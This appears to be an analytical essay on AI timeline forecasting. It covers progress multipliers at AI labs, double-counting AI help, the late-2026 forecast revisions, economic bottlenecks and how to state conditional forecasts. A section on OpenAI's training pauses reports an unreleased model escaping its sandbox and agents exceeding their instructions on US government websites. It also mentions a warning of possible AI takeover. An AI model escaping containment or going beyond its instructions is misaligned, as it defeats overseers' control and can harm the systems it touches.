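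The two positions are compatible because eight-hour AI may save only a few months by itself, while the whole period of partial automation saves a year and a half.

The multiplier for eight-hour AI now looks too low, though the evidence is mixed. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so they had not quite reached the eight-hour level. At about the same time, METR's findings implied a multiplier of around 1.7 at Anthropic. Anthropic's agents may be much better than OpenAI's, AI at this level may help more than assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high.

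### Counting the same help twice

A forecaster who multiplies a past trend by the effect of AI help has to check how much of that help the trend already includes. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's findings, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards on the capabilities index that METR used.

Suppose a milestone is 90 points away. There are several ways to estimate the wait:

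| Calculation | Points a year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 15 | 6.0 years |
| Old pace × 1.7 | 25.5 | 3.5 years |
| Recent pace | 29 | 3.1 years |
| Recent pace × 1.7 | 49 | 1.8 years |

The recent pace already includes AI's help, so multiplying it by 1.7 counts that help twice and sets the date more than a year too early. Multiplying the old pace by 1.7 counts the help once but leaves out everything else that sped up Anthropic's progress. Leaving out those other causes is reasonable if they were temporary, such as a single unusually large model, but if they last, the recent pace without the multiplier is the better guide.

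A forecast can legitimately add the effect of further growth in AI help. If the multiplier rises from 1.7 to 2.5, the pace should rise from 29 points a year to 29 × 2.5/1.7, or about 43.

The baseline matters just as much for forecasts that use METR's time horizon. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. Going from four-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about six months of work requires eight doublings:

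| Baseline | Doubling time | Wait if the trend continues | Wait at 1.7 times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 210 days | 4.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 2024 | 185 days | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 2025 | 135 days | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

Using the 2025 trend instead of the historical one brings the date forward by more than a year and a half, even without a multiplier. The historical trend includes almost no help from AI, but it also misses most of the gains from reinforcement learning, which sped up progress independently of that help. METR's comparison period covers most of 2024 and 2025, so a multiplier of 1.7 should be applied to a doubling time between 135 and 185 days. The wait is then 1.7 to 2.4 years, assuming that the growth of time horizons speeds up in proportion to the index.

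A forecast can also include a speedup from AI that hasn't happened yet. Early in 2026, Greenblatt found AI more useful for research than expected and concluded that progress that year would be faster. In a footnote to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt warned against counting this speedup twice. The earlier forecast had already assumed that progress would accelerate as AI approached full automation. A forecaster who learns that the acceleration has begun early should move it earlier in the forecast without adding a second one.

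Greenblatt's reaction to Anthropic's staff survey shows that faster progress may explain only part of a forecast revision. In April, Greenblatt's best guess for labor uplift at Anthropic was 1.55, which corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 1.2. The survey's fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.5 times as fast as under the April guess, which would cut the median wait for an Automated Coder from four years to about 2.7. The remaining reduction, to Redwood Research's 1.3 years, has to come from AI being closer to the milestone.

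### Earlier dates in the first half of 2026

Forecasters made the first revisions of 2026 mostly because models were better than expected. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This reversed part of the delay the AI Futures Project had added to its forecasts in December.

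They had two main reasons, neither of which depends on a higher progress multiplier. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. He had thought it would have to complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person three years, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to reduce this to one year.

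Greenblatt's revision had similar causes. Greenblatt raised the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. Several models in a row had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and AI had completed large software projects that would take people months or years. These projects were easy to check, so an agent could write tests and keep fixing its work until it passed. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, after expecting it to be only 4 times as long.

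This evidence applies only partly to AI research. Agents can use the same method to write a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, but many results in AI research take a lot of resources to check, and others take judgment to interpret. Greenblatt found that AI's taste and judgment were still poor in many fields and were improving substantially more slowly than its general ability as an agent. This is one reason the probability stayed below a third.

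Subtracting one median forecast date from another overstates how long the stage between them will probably take, as Greenblatt's forecasts show. The median date for "parity" in AI research, when a lab would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, was early 2031. The median for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about three and a half years later. Yet Greenblatt's median wait between the two was only about 1.75 years, given parity before 2035. Each stage has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median further out.

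In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their dates only slightly, but they began to use uplift to gauge how far AI still had to go. Kokotajlo put the uplift in coding at 2 and assumed the part above 1 would keep doubling every five months. He guessed an Automated Coder would give an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. This simple calculation leaves out any change in the pace of AI progress.

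### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic caused a much larger revision. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50 percent. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

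They took METR's central estimate of Anthropic's pace and removed the part not due to AI, which left a multiplier of about 1.7. They estimated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In April, they had judged that events were moving only about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, though that comparison covered many measures besides acceleration.

The figure surprised them because their model had made it look very unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, it had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026. They therefore tried several other ways of estimating the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher:

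| Method | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The faster pace continues but rises no further |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Reports are accurate and uplift grows exponentially |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Tasks keep moving up the levels at the recent rate |
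| Extend the growth in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the one before |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | A software intelligence explosion occurs |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's finding | February 2027 | The multiplier really is 1.7 |

For research taste, the date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For uplift per index point, the date is December if the staff's reports are accurate. It moves up to July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, because uplift must then have risen more steeply since.

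The straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes that AI help won't speed up progress any further. A forecaster can therefore accept that date without believing in a self-sustaining feedback loop, provided that the recent pace holds and AI's research taste is as good as the method assumes.

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because several of them rely on Anthropic's index scores, staff reports or task records. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or its benchmark gains carry over poorly to real research, more than one date will be too early for the same reason.

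### Why filtering the model gives February

Lifland and colleagues filtered the AI Futures Model by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI's multiplier matched their estimate for November 2026. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the futures had reached a multiplier of 1.7 by then.

The remaining futures were unusual in ways that also brought later milestones closer. Most had AI with good research taste, which in the median case matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. Unlike the straight-line method, the model also lets further automation raise the pace after November. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these futures was February 2027.

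The forecast date moved later when Lifland and colleagues required a multiplier of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. In most of the futures that reached 1.7 in November, the multiplier had risen faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November. The added requirement therefore selects futures with slower growth, which take longer to reach the forecast milestone.

Filtering takes the estimate of 1.7 as given, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of only 1.3. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80 percent chance to a multiplier near 1.2, 16 percent to one near 1.4 and 4 percent to one of 1.7 or more. Suppose also that METR's findings were ten times as likely with a multiplier of 1.7 as with 1.2, and twice as likely as with 1.4. The forecaster's chance of 1.7 or more should then rise from 4 to 20 percent, but filtering raises it to 100 percent.

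But a forecaster who has lost confidence in the old model should also put less weight on the 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Until someone finds the error, February 2027 is better read as the result of combining METR's central estimate with a model that failed to predict that estimate. The forecasters themselves predict that the milestone will probably arrive sometime in 2027, which is less precise but easier to defend.

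### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra drew an even more dramatic conclusion from METR's report. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

For example, the multipliers of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November can produce projections that differ by more than a year, depending on how the multiplier is assumed to grow. If it keeps rising by the same amount every half-year, work that would have taken six years at the old pace takes 2.2 years. If it instead rises by the same percentage for each equal amount of progress, that work takes 1.1 years.

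Compounding also makes the date very sensitive to the earlier measurement. The next table keeps the multiplier at 1.7 in November and varies the figure for May:

| Multiplier in May | Time to do six years of work | Multiplier at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.5 months | 240 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 years | 32 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 years | 8 |

Nobody knows the May figure well enough to choose between these rows. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the general point that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can lead to very different dates.

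A multiplier of 32 looks implausible while people still do part of the research. Under Greenblatt's formula, it would require a labor uplift of more than 1,000, far outside the formula's intended range. But capping the multiplier at 10 would barely change the date. The six years of work would take about 1.2 years instead of 1.1, because most of that time passes while the multiplier is low. A cap of 3 would stretch the wait to 2.1 years. Bottlenecks therefore delay the milestone substantially only if they take effect while the multiplier is still low.

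METR found no obvious bottleneck of that kind for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details. The compounding projection also assumes we know how many years of progress at the old pace remain, and for superintelligence that number is a guess.

### Other forecasters' revisions

According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz says Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

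The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved to an earlier forecast within a few months. Earlier in 2026, Patel would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. Patel drew partly on METR's report and partly on what AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, implied for AI research. The new forecast therefore reflects both faster progress and a higher estimate of what AI can already do.

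Mowshowitz accepted the direction of these changes but thought some people were going too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, though unless there was a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argued that many people were reacting late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. If he is right, the November revisions were large partly because the previous forecasts were out of date.

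### The case for smaller revisions

Tadepalli (2026) raised the most detailed objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but came to doubt that labor uplift at Anthropic was anywhere near high enough to explain them. He calculated that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, than give up its best models. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

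The OpenAI survey described earlier asked about similar trades. To use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, the median respondent would give up either 40 percent of the team's staff or 30 percent of its compute. Tadepalli converts these answers into a labor uplift of about 1.3 and a progress multiplier of 1.10 to 1.12. With that multiplier, six years of work would take about 5.4 years, nearly two years longer than with a multiplier of 1.7.

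The survey measures only the uplift gained since GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers, so 1.3 underestimates the total help AI gives. The figure is more comparable to METR's estimate, because METR's baseline period ended shortly before GPT-5.2 appeared. But the survey answers come from a different lab, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher.

He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers extra chips. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in labor uplift. If this speedup came on top of the other causes METR allowed for, AI's multiplier would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7, and the six years of work would take 4.5 years instead of 3.5.

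Google DeepMind's public models caught up with much of the competition in autumn 2026, and its measurements of research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli also argues that if AI help were decisive, the labs with the best internal models should have kept their lead. DeepMind's catch-up is fairly weak evidence against a multiplier of 1.7. In half a year, a lab with that multiplier would pull ahead of a rival with a multiplier of 1.2 by only about three months of progress at the old pace, and a good new model could easily make up the difference.

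Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company records raises a different problem, which is how much work remains. If AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks, the remaining work may take more than six years at the old pace. If it would take ten, a multiplier of 1.7 would still leave a wait of almost six years.

Tadepalli's objection to the dates for superintelligence doesn't depend on the size of the multiplier. In the AI Futures Model, the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI is more AI research, so faster research brings both dates forward. People who expect a long wait often argue that this step depends on things AI research alone can't supply, such as data from other fields. METR studied how fast AI is improving at well-specified tasks and how much it helps with AI research. For people who expect a long wait, its findings could justify an earlier date for automated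 AI research but barely change the date for superintelligence.

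## Does faster AI research bring economic transformation sooner?

AI can reach a milestone many years before the economy changes much. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that in another 2025 discussion, Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more for AI to drive substantial economic growth. Faster AI research brings forward the date when AI can do all remote work, but its effect on when substantial growth begins depends on the steps in between.

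### Between capable AI and a changed economy

Much of the economy needs skills outside software, including physical ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say the two main barriers to useful robots are controlling them and making them cheaply. Control is largely a software problem, so faster AI research should help. Costs fall mainly as factories make more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse put production of humanoid robots at about 10,000 a year in 2025. Reaching a billion a year would take nearly 17 doublings, which means nearly 17 years if output doubled every year, or a little over eight if it doubled every six months.

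AI also needs data on how people do particular jobs. Firms keep some of this data private, and nobody has recorded much of the rest. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that current models' weak ability to learn limits their productivity. Better algorithms could let AI learn a job from fewer examples, but somebody would still have to collect them.

Economic transformation also depends on firms adopting the technology. A participant in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks had not appeared so far. This suggests that tools needing only a subscription can spread quickly, but it shows less about how quickly a manufacturer would rebuild its production lines. Faster AI research makes products more worth adopting, but it does much less to change contracts or overcome staff resistance.

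Equipment and regulation depend least on AI research. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting permits, and a drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Rules can add further delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice.

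For example, suppose AI that can do all remote work is six years away at the old pace, and AI research then doubles its speed. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt assumed, AI progress as a whole becomes about 1.7 times as fast and the six years shrink to 3.6. The effect on the economy could still be large, small or zero:

| Later steps | Wait for transformation at the old pace | Wait with faster AI research |
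|---|---|---|
| Begin after the milestone and take ten years | 16 years | 13.6 years |
| Begin after the milestone, and the faster research also halves them to five years | 16 years | 8.6 years |
| Begin now and take 14 years however good AI is | 14 years | 14 years |

### Weak links in the economy

In an influential 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that AI could in principle cause explosive growth by replacing people in producing ideas. But according to the literature review *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they also found that growth remains limited by the sectors that are hard to improve.

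When some sectors become more productive, the sectors that improve slowly come to take up more of the economy and hold down its growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. For example, farm productivity has risen so much that agriculture now makes up less than 1 percent of American GDP, so doubling it again would add little to national income.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out the largest gain from automating a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and AI becomes infinitely productive at them, output is multiplied by

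(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks across the whole economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Half of everything paid to labor, a rough stand-in for all the work that people could do remotely, makes up about a third. The formula gives these increases in GDP:

| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
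| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. With that value, AI that did all remote work infinitely well would raise GDP by less than a fifth, because people would still have to do the rest of the work.

Growth therefore depends mostly on how quickly machines take over further tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950. This estimate is uncertain because they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over. If the true rate of automation was half what they measured, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than workers would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

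They then simulated two futures. If machines keep improving at the historical rate for business as a whole, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

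Tasks are equally strong complements in both simulations, so weak links alone don't imply slow growth. The dates differ because machines improve faster in the second simulation and take over tasks sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly due to automation coming earlier than Jones considers possible.

Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that Jones makes this argument while fully accepting rapid progress in AI. However, Jones and Tonetti's model uses a single process to automate both ordinary production and research, so forecasters can't use it to represent a lab that automates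 AI research years before the rest of the economy catches up.

### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to eventually cause explosive economic growth, but mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they argue that in the wider economy, as in research, the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, so even a steady rate of automation can cause growth to accelerate suddenly when few tasks are left to automate.

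In Epoch AI's essay on broad automation, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research is too small a part of the economy to drive this change. American labor productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute only about 0.4 points of that growth to research and development, and around half of it to giving workers more equipment and other capital. They estimate that 1 percent more labor raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times as much as 1 percent more research.

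These figures may understate the effect of research on output, because firms capture only part of the value of their discoveries and better equipment often depends on earlier research. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that if research explained all growth in productivity beyond what extra labor and capital account for, its effect on output would be about half that of labor instead of a fifth.

They also expect AI to automate much ordinary work before it can fully take over research. They judged that only six of 14 tasks done by medical scientists needed abstract reasoning alone. The others included preparing tissue samples and operating laboratory equipment. This example fits AI research poorly, since most AI research happens on computers. By 2026, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code. But their prediction concerns full automation, which no lab has reached.

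In Erdil's account, acceleration comes from reinvestment. AI does more work, the economy produces more, and firms spend part of the extra income on chips, power plants and factories, which allow AI to do still more work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates this loop in three parts:

1. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute.
2. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks and provides more AI labor for each.
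3. Automation raises output, and the economy invests part of the increase in more AI.

GATE makes rapid construction more expensive, which slows the loop, but it leaves out the supply of training data and all productivity growth unrelated to AI. It also assumes a planner who divides spending optimally between consumption and investment. Actual firms may invest too little or build the wrong things, so a date from GATE follows from its assumptions and is not a prediction of how businesses will behave.

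Erdil's 2025 forecast used spending on AI chips to estimate how much work AI would do. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would take seven to eight years to match the roughly $20 trillion a year that Erdil estimated people earn from remote work. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so he forecast about 20 years instead. According to Todd's figures, revenue growth at the leading AI companies has since sped up, although part of that acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

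By November 2026, Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, had moved his median forecast for full automation to 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would greatly accelerate its own progress within three years on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. The host summarized Erdil's view as around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50 percent.

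Erdil also expected that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be progress on one of the weak links, but the economic effect would depend on how many robots factories could make.

### Could very capable AI remove these limits?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably deliver a century of technological progress in under ten years. Using the earlier growth model with inputs for the whole economy, they find that progress ten times as fast for a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. They expect AI research effort to grow fivefold a year once it matches the human total, even if AI developers could no longer increase the size of training runs. At that rate, it would grow ten-million-fold in ten years.

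They offer several reasons why physical experiments would not prevent this:

- Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could move ahead while others lagged.
- AI could reuse old data, run simulations and spend enormous effort on designing the most informative experiments.
- High returns would lead people to build more laboratories, and robots could later run them.

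The first reason is weak as an argument about economic growth. Fast progress in a few fields need not raise growth much if those fields become a smaller share of spending, as farming did. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this in a footnote.

Their calculation also depends on how easily cognitive work can replace physical inputs. When they include laboratories and equipment, they set σ between cognitive and physical inputs at 1, with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive work. More cognitive work alone can then raise research effort without limit. If σ were 0.5 and physical inputs stayed fixed, even unlimited cognitive work could raise research effort at most 3.3-fold, making progress only about 2.5 times as fast. Their conclusion would then require a rapid expansion of laboratories and equipment as well as a great deal of AI labor.

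MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such an expansion because robots could build more robots and factories. If automated factories took two years to build as many new factories as already existed, and used three-quarters of their capacity to do so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Permit requirements could slow this down, but a country that waived them would gain a large economic and military advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the buildup would start gradually because people would have to help make the first advanced robots.

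Davidson makes a similar case about data in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Today's AI needs far more examples than a person to learn a new skill. Davidson expects that during a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers will find learning methods at least as efficient as a human's. A thousand people recording their work for four months could then provide more than 300 years of experience in a job.

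Davidson argues that efficient learning methods found on computer tasks should also work on most other jobs. Similarly, the learning method behind AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, mastered both chess and Go, even though a model trained to play chess can't play Go. But Davidson is unsure how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. His forecast for ordinary work therefore depends on a breakthrough that faster AI research makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

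Many companies would hesitate to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson suggests that AI companies could pay very high prices for it, or train a separate AI that only the company supplying the data could use. Distrust, staff resistance or legal barriers could still prevent a deal. In competitive industries, he expects firms that adopt AI to put pressure on the others. He guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in those industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

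Data could also slow AI research itself. Current models understand existing methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, and no such material would exist for methods AI had just invented. Improving data would also become harder once AI had surpassed the experts who now supply it. Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, but he thinks data could cause a significant delay earlier, while labs are still trying to automate AI research fully.

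### What a doubling of research speed implies

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to differences in how seriously people take weak links. Forecasters have to estimate how soon AI will learn tasks outside software and whether it can speed up the remaining physical work.

A forecaster who agrees with Jones would first need to know where AI is improving faster. If it is only getting better at software, the effect on GDP is close to that in the first column of the table above, and the date of economic transformation barely moves. If faster research also leads to earlier automation of work in hospitals, factories and construction, the economy could move from Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation toward their fast one.

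On Erdil and Besiroglu's view, news of faster AI research matters less than growth in chip production, robots and AI's share of ordinary work. In the example where the later steps take ten years, transformation comes at most 2.4 years sooner, and no sooner if the supply of equipment sets the date. The forecaster should still raise the chance of a software intelligence explosion somewhat, because faster research is evidence that the feedback loop is stronger than Erdil assumed.

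For someone who accepts MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument and Davidson's, AI research accounts for most of the wait. If they already expected AI to compress the later steps into two years, doubling the speed of research cuts the total from eight years to 5.6. That is a 30 percent reduction, compared with 15 percent when the later steps take ten years. They should not also shorten the two years unless the news suggests that AI will be better at removing the remaining obstacles than they had assumed.

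## How should forecasters state the conditions on their predictions?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming that something else happens. An all-things-considered forecast covers every way the future could go, weighting each by its probability. Forecasters who agree about how AI affects research can still publish very different numbers if they give different kinds of forecast.

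Suppose a forecaster sees a 40 percent chance that AI progress accelerates strongly during 2027. If it does, the forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that a lab reaches some milestone by the end of 2028. If it doesn't, the chance is 20 percent. The all-things-considered forecast is

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

A journalist could quote the forecaster correctly and still make the milestone sound likely by giving only the 70 percent figure, or remote by giving only the 20 percent figure.

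The overall figure can also mislead on its own. A forecaster who gives 70 percent if progress accelerates strongly and 20 percent if it doesn't can publish the same overall figure, 40 percent, as one who gives 40 percent either way. If new evidence doubled the chance of strong acceleration from 40 to 80 percent, the first forecaster should move to 60 percent, while the second shouldn't move.

In November, Lifland and colleagues published a model-based forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027, which applies only if AI's progress multiplier is 1.7. They also published their all-things-considered view that this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, which still assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

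### Conditions and causes

The gap between 70 and 20 percent is not necessarily the effect of acceleration. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who expects a weak economy if the Democrats win, but only because voters tend to reject the governing party when the economy is already weak.

The same problem arises with AI, because progress is more likely to accelerate if AI is already close to automating research. Suppose the forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures and counts how many reach the milestone:

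| | Strong acceleration | No strong acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already close | 25 of 30 (83%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| AI is further away | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| All futures | 28 of 40 (70%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

Acceleration adds only 23 percentage points when AI is equally close in both cases. The rest of the 50-point gap arises because AI is usually closer in the futures where progress accelerates. Someone who has just seen progress accelerate should use the 70 percent forecast, but a government that wants to know how much preventing acceleration would lower the chance should use the 23-point difference.

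Such a table would have over a thousand branches for ten variables, and few people would fill it in. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier, it found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### What a forecast should state

A forecast of AI progress should state at least five things:

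- The milestone and the deadline, including who decides whether a lab has reached it and whether an unreleased model counts.
- Whether the forecast includes AI's help with research, and how much help it assumes. Otherwise readers may add the speed-up a second time.
- The baseline period for any claim about pace. "Twice as fast" means little until readers know which years it refers to.
- How fast computing power grows, for both training runs and experiments.
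- Whether the forecast excludes a deliberate slowdown, and how large a slowdown would count.

Forecasters should also state how likely they think the event is to happen by the date they give. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the AI 2027 scenario described what its creators saw as the most likely course of events. Their median dates were later, because progress could take much longer than expected but not much less time. Readers who thought the forecast gave even odds by 2027 misread it.

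Whether a forecast counts unreleased models can matter a great deal. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The delay would push back a milestone that depends on public release, but not one that depends on what a lab's best model can do.

### OpenAI's training pauses

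Forecasters can no longer treat a deliberate slowdown as a remote possibility, as they could before 2026. In August of that year, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026) counts this as the second halt in three months in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, and reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

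A forecast that assumes "no deliberate slowdown" is hard to test if it doesn't define a slowdown. If the milestone is late, the forecaster can point to any short pause and say the condition wasn't met. Yet a pause of a week or two has little direct effect on a forecast, since it would delay the company's next milestone by no more than that even if all progress stopped.

A much longer slowdown is possible. In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace automated AI development. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at publication, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Condon quotes President Trump as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

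Rapid acceleration gives people more reason to stop, so a slowdown is most likely in the futures that would otherwise reach the milestone soonest. Suppose the 70 and 20 percent in the earlier example assume no slowdown. The forecaster then adds these estimates:

| | Chance of a slowdown | Chance of the milestone without a slowdown | Chance of the milestone with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong acceleration (40%) | 40% | 70% | 20% |
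| No strong acceleration (60%) | 10% | 20% | 5% |

Allowing for a slowdown reduces the overall chance of the milestone from 40 to 31 percent.

"If nobody slows down" can also mean two things. The chance of the milestone is 40 percent if the phrase means that a slowdown is somehow impossible, but 35 percent if it means the futures in which nobody happens to slow down, because a smaller share of those futures contain strong acceleration. A bet would test the 35 percent figure if the organizers canceled it after a slowdown.

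### Rewriting a vague prediction

"AI could automate AI research by 2028" is almost impossible to get wrong. "Could" fits any probability above zero, "automate" might mean half the work or all of it, and "by 2028" might mean the start or the end of the year. With the numbers above, a forecaster could write instead:

> There is a 31 percent chance that at least one AI company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher, released or not, by December 31, 2028, as judged by a named panel with access to company records. This forecast includes AI's help with research. Training and experiment compute each grow threefold a year unless there is a slowdown, meaning that the leading company stops frontier training for more than three months. There is a 40 percent chance of strong acceleration, meaning that during 2027 at least one company's effective compute grows at twice its average rate from March 2024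 to October 2025, counted in doublings per year. The chance of a slowdown is 40 percent with strong acceleration and 10 percent without it. If there is no slowdown, the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the deadline is 70 percent with strong acceleration and 20 percent without it. If there is a slowdown, these chances fall to 20 and 5 percent.

This is too long for a headline, but a forecaster can put the 31 percent there and the rest in a note. A reader who thinks a slowdown is less likely can then recalculate the forecast without guessing its assumptions.

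### METR's pilot survey

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey that tested conditional questions about AI research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts, who had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters, who had an excellent record of predicting world events.

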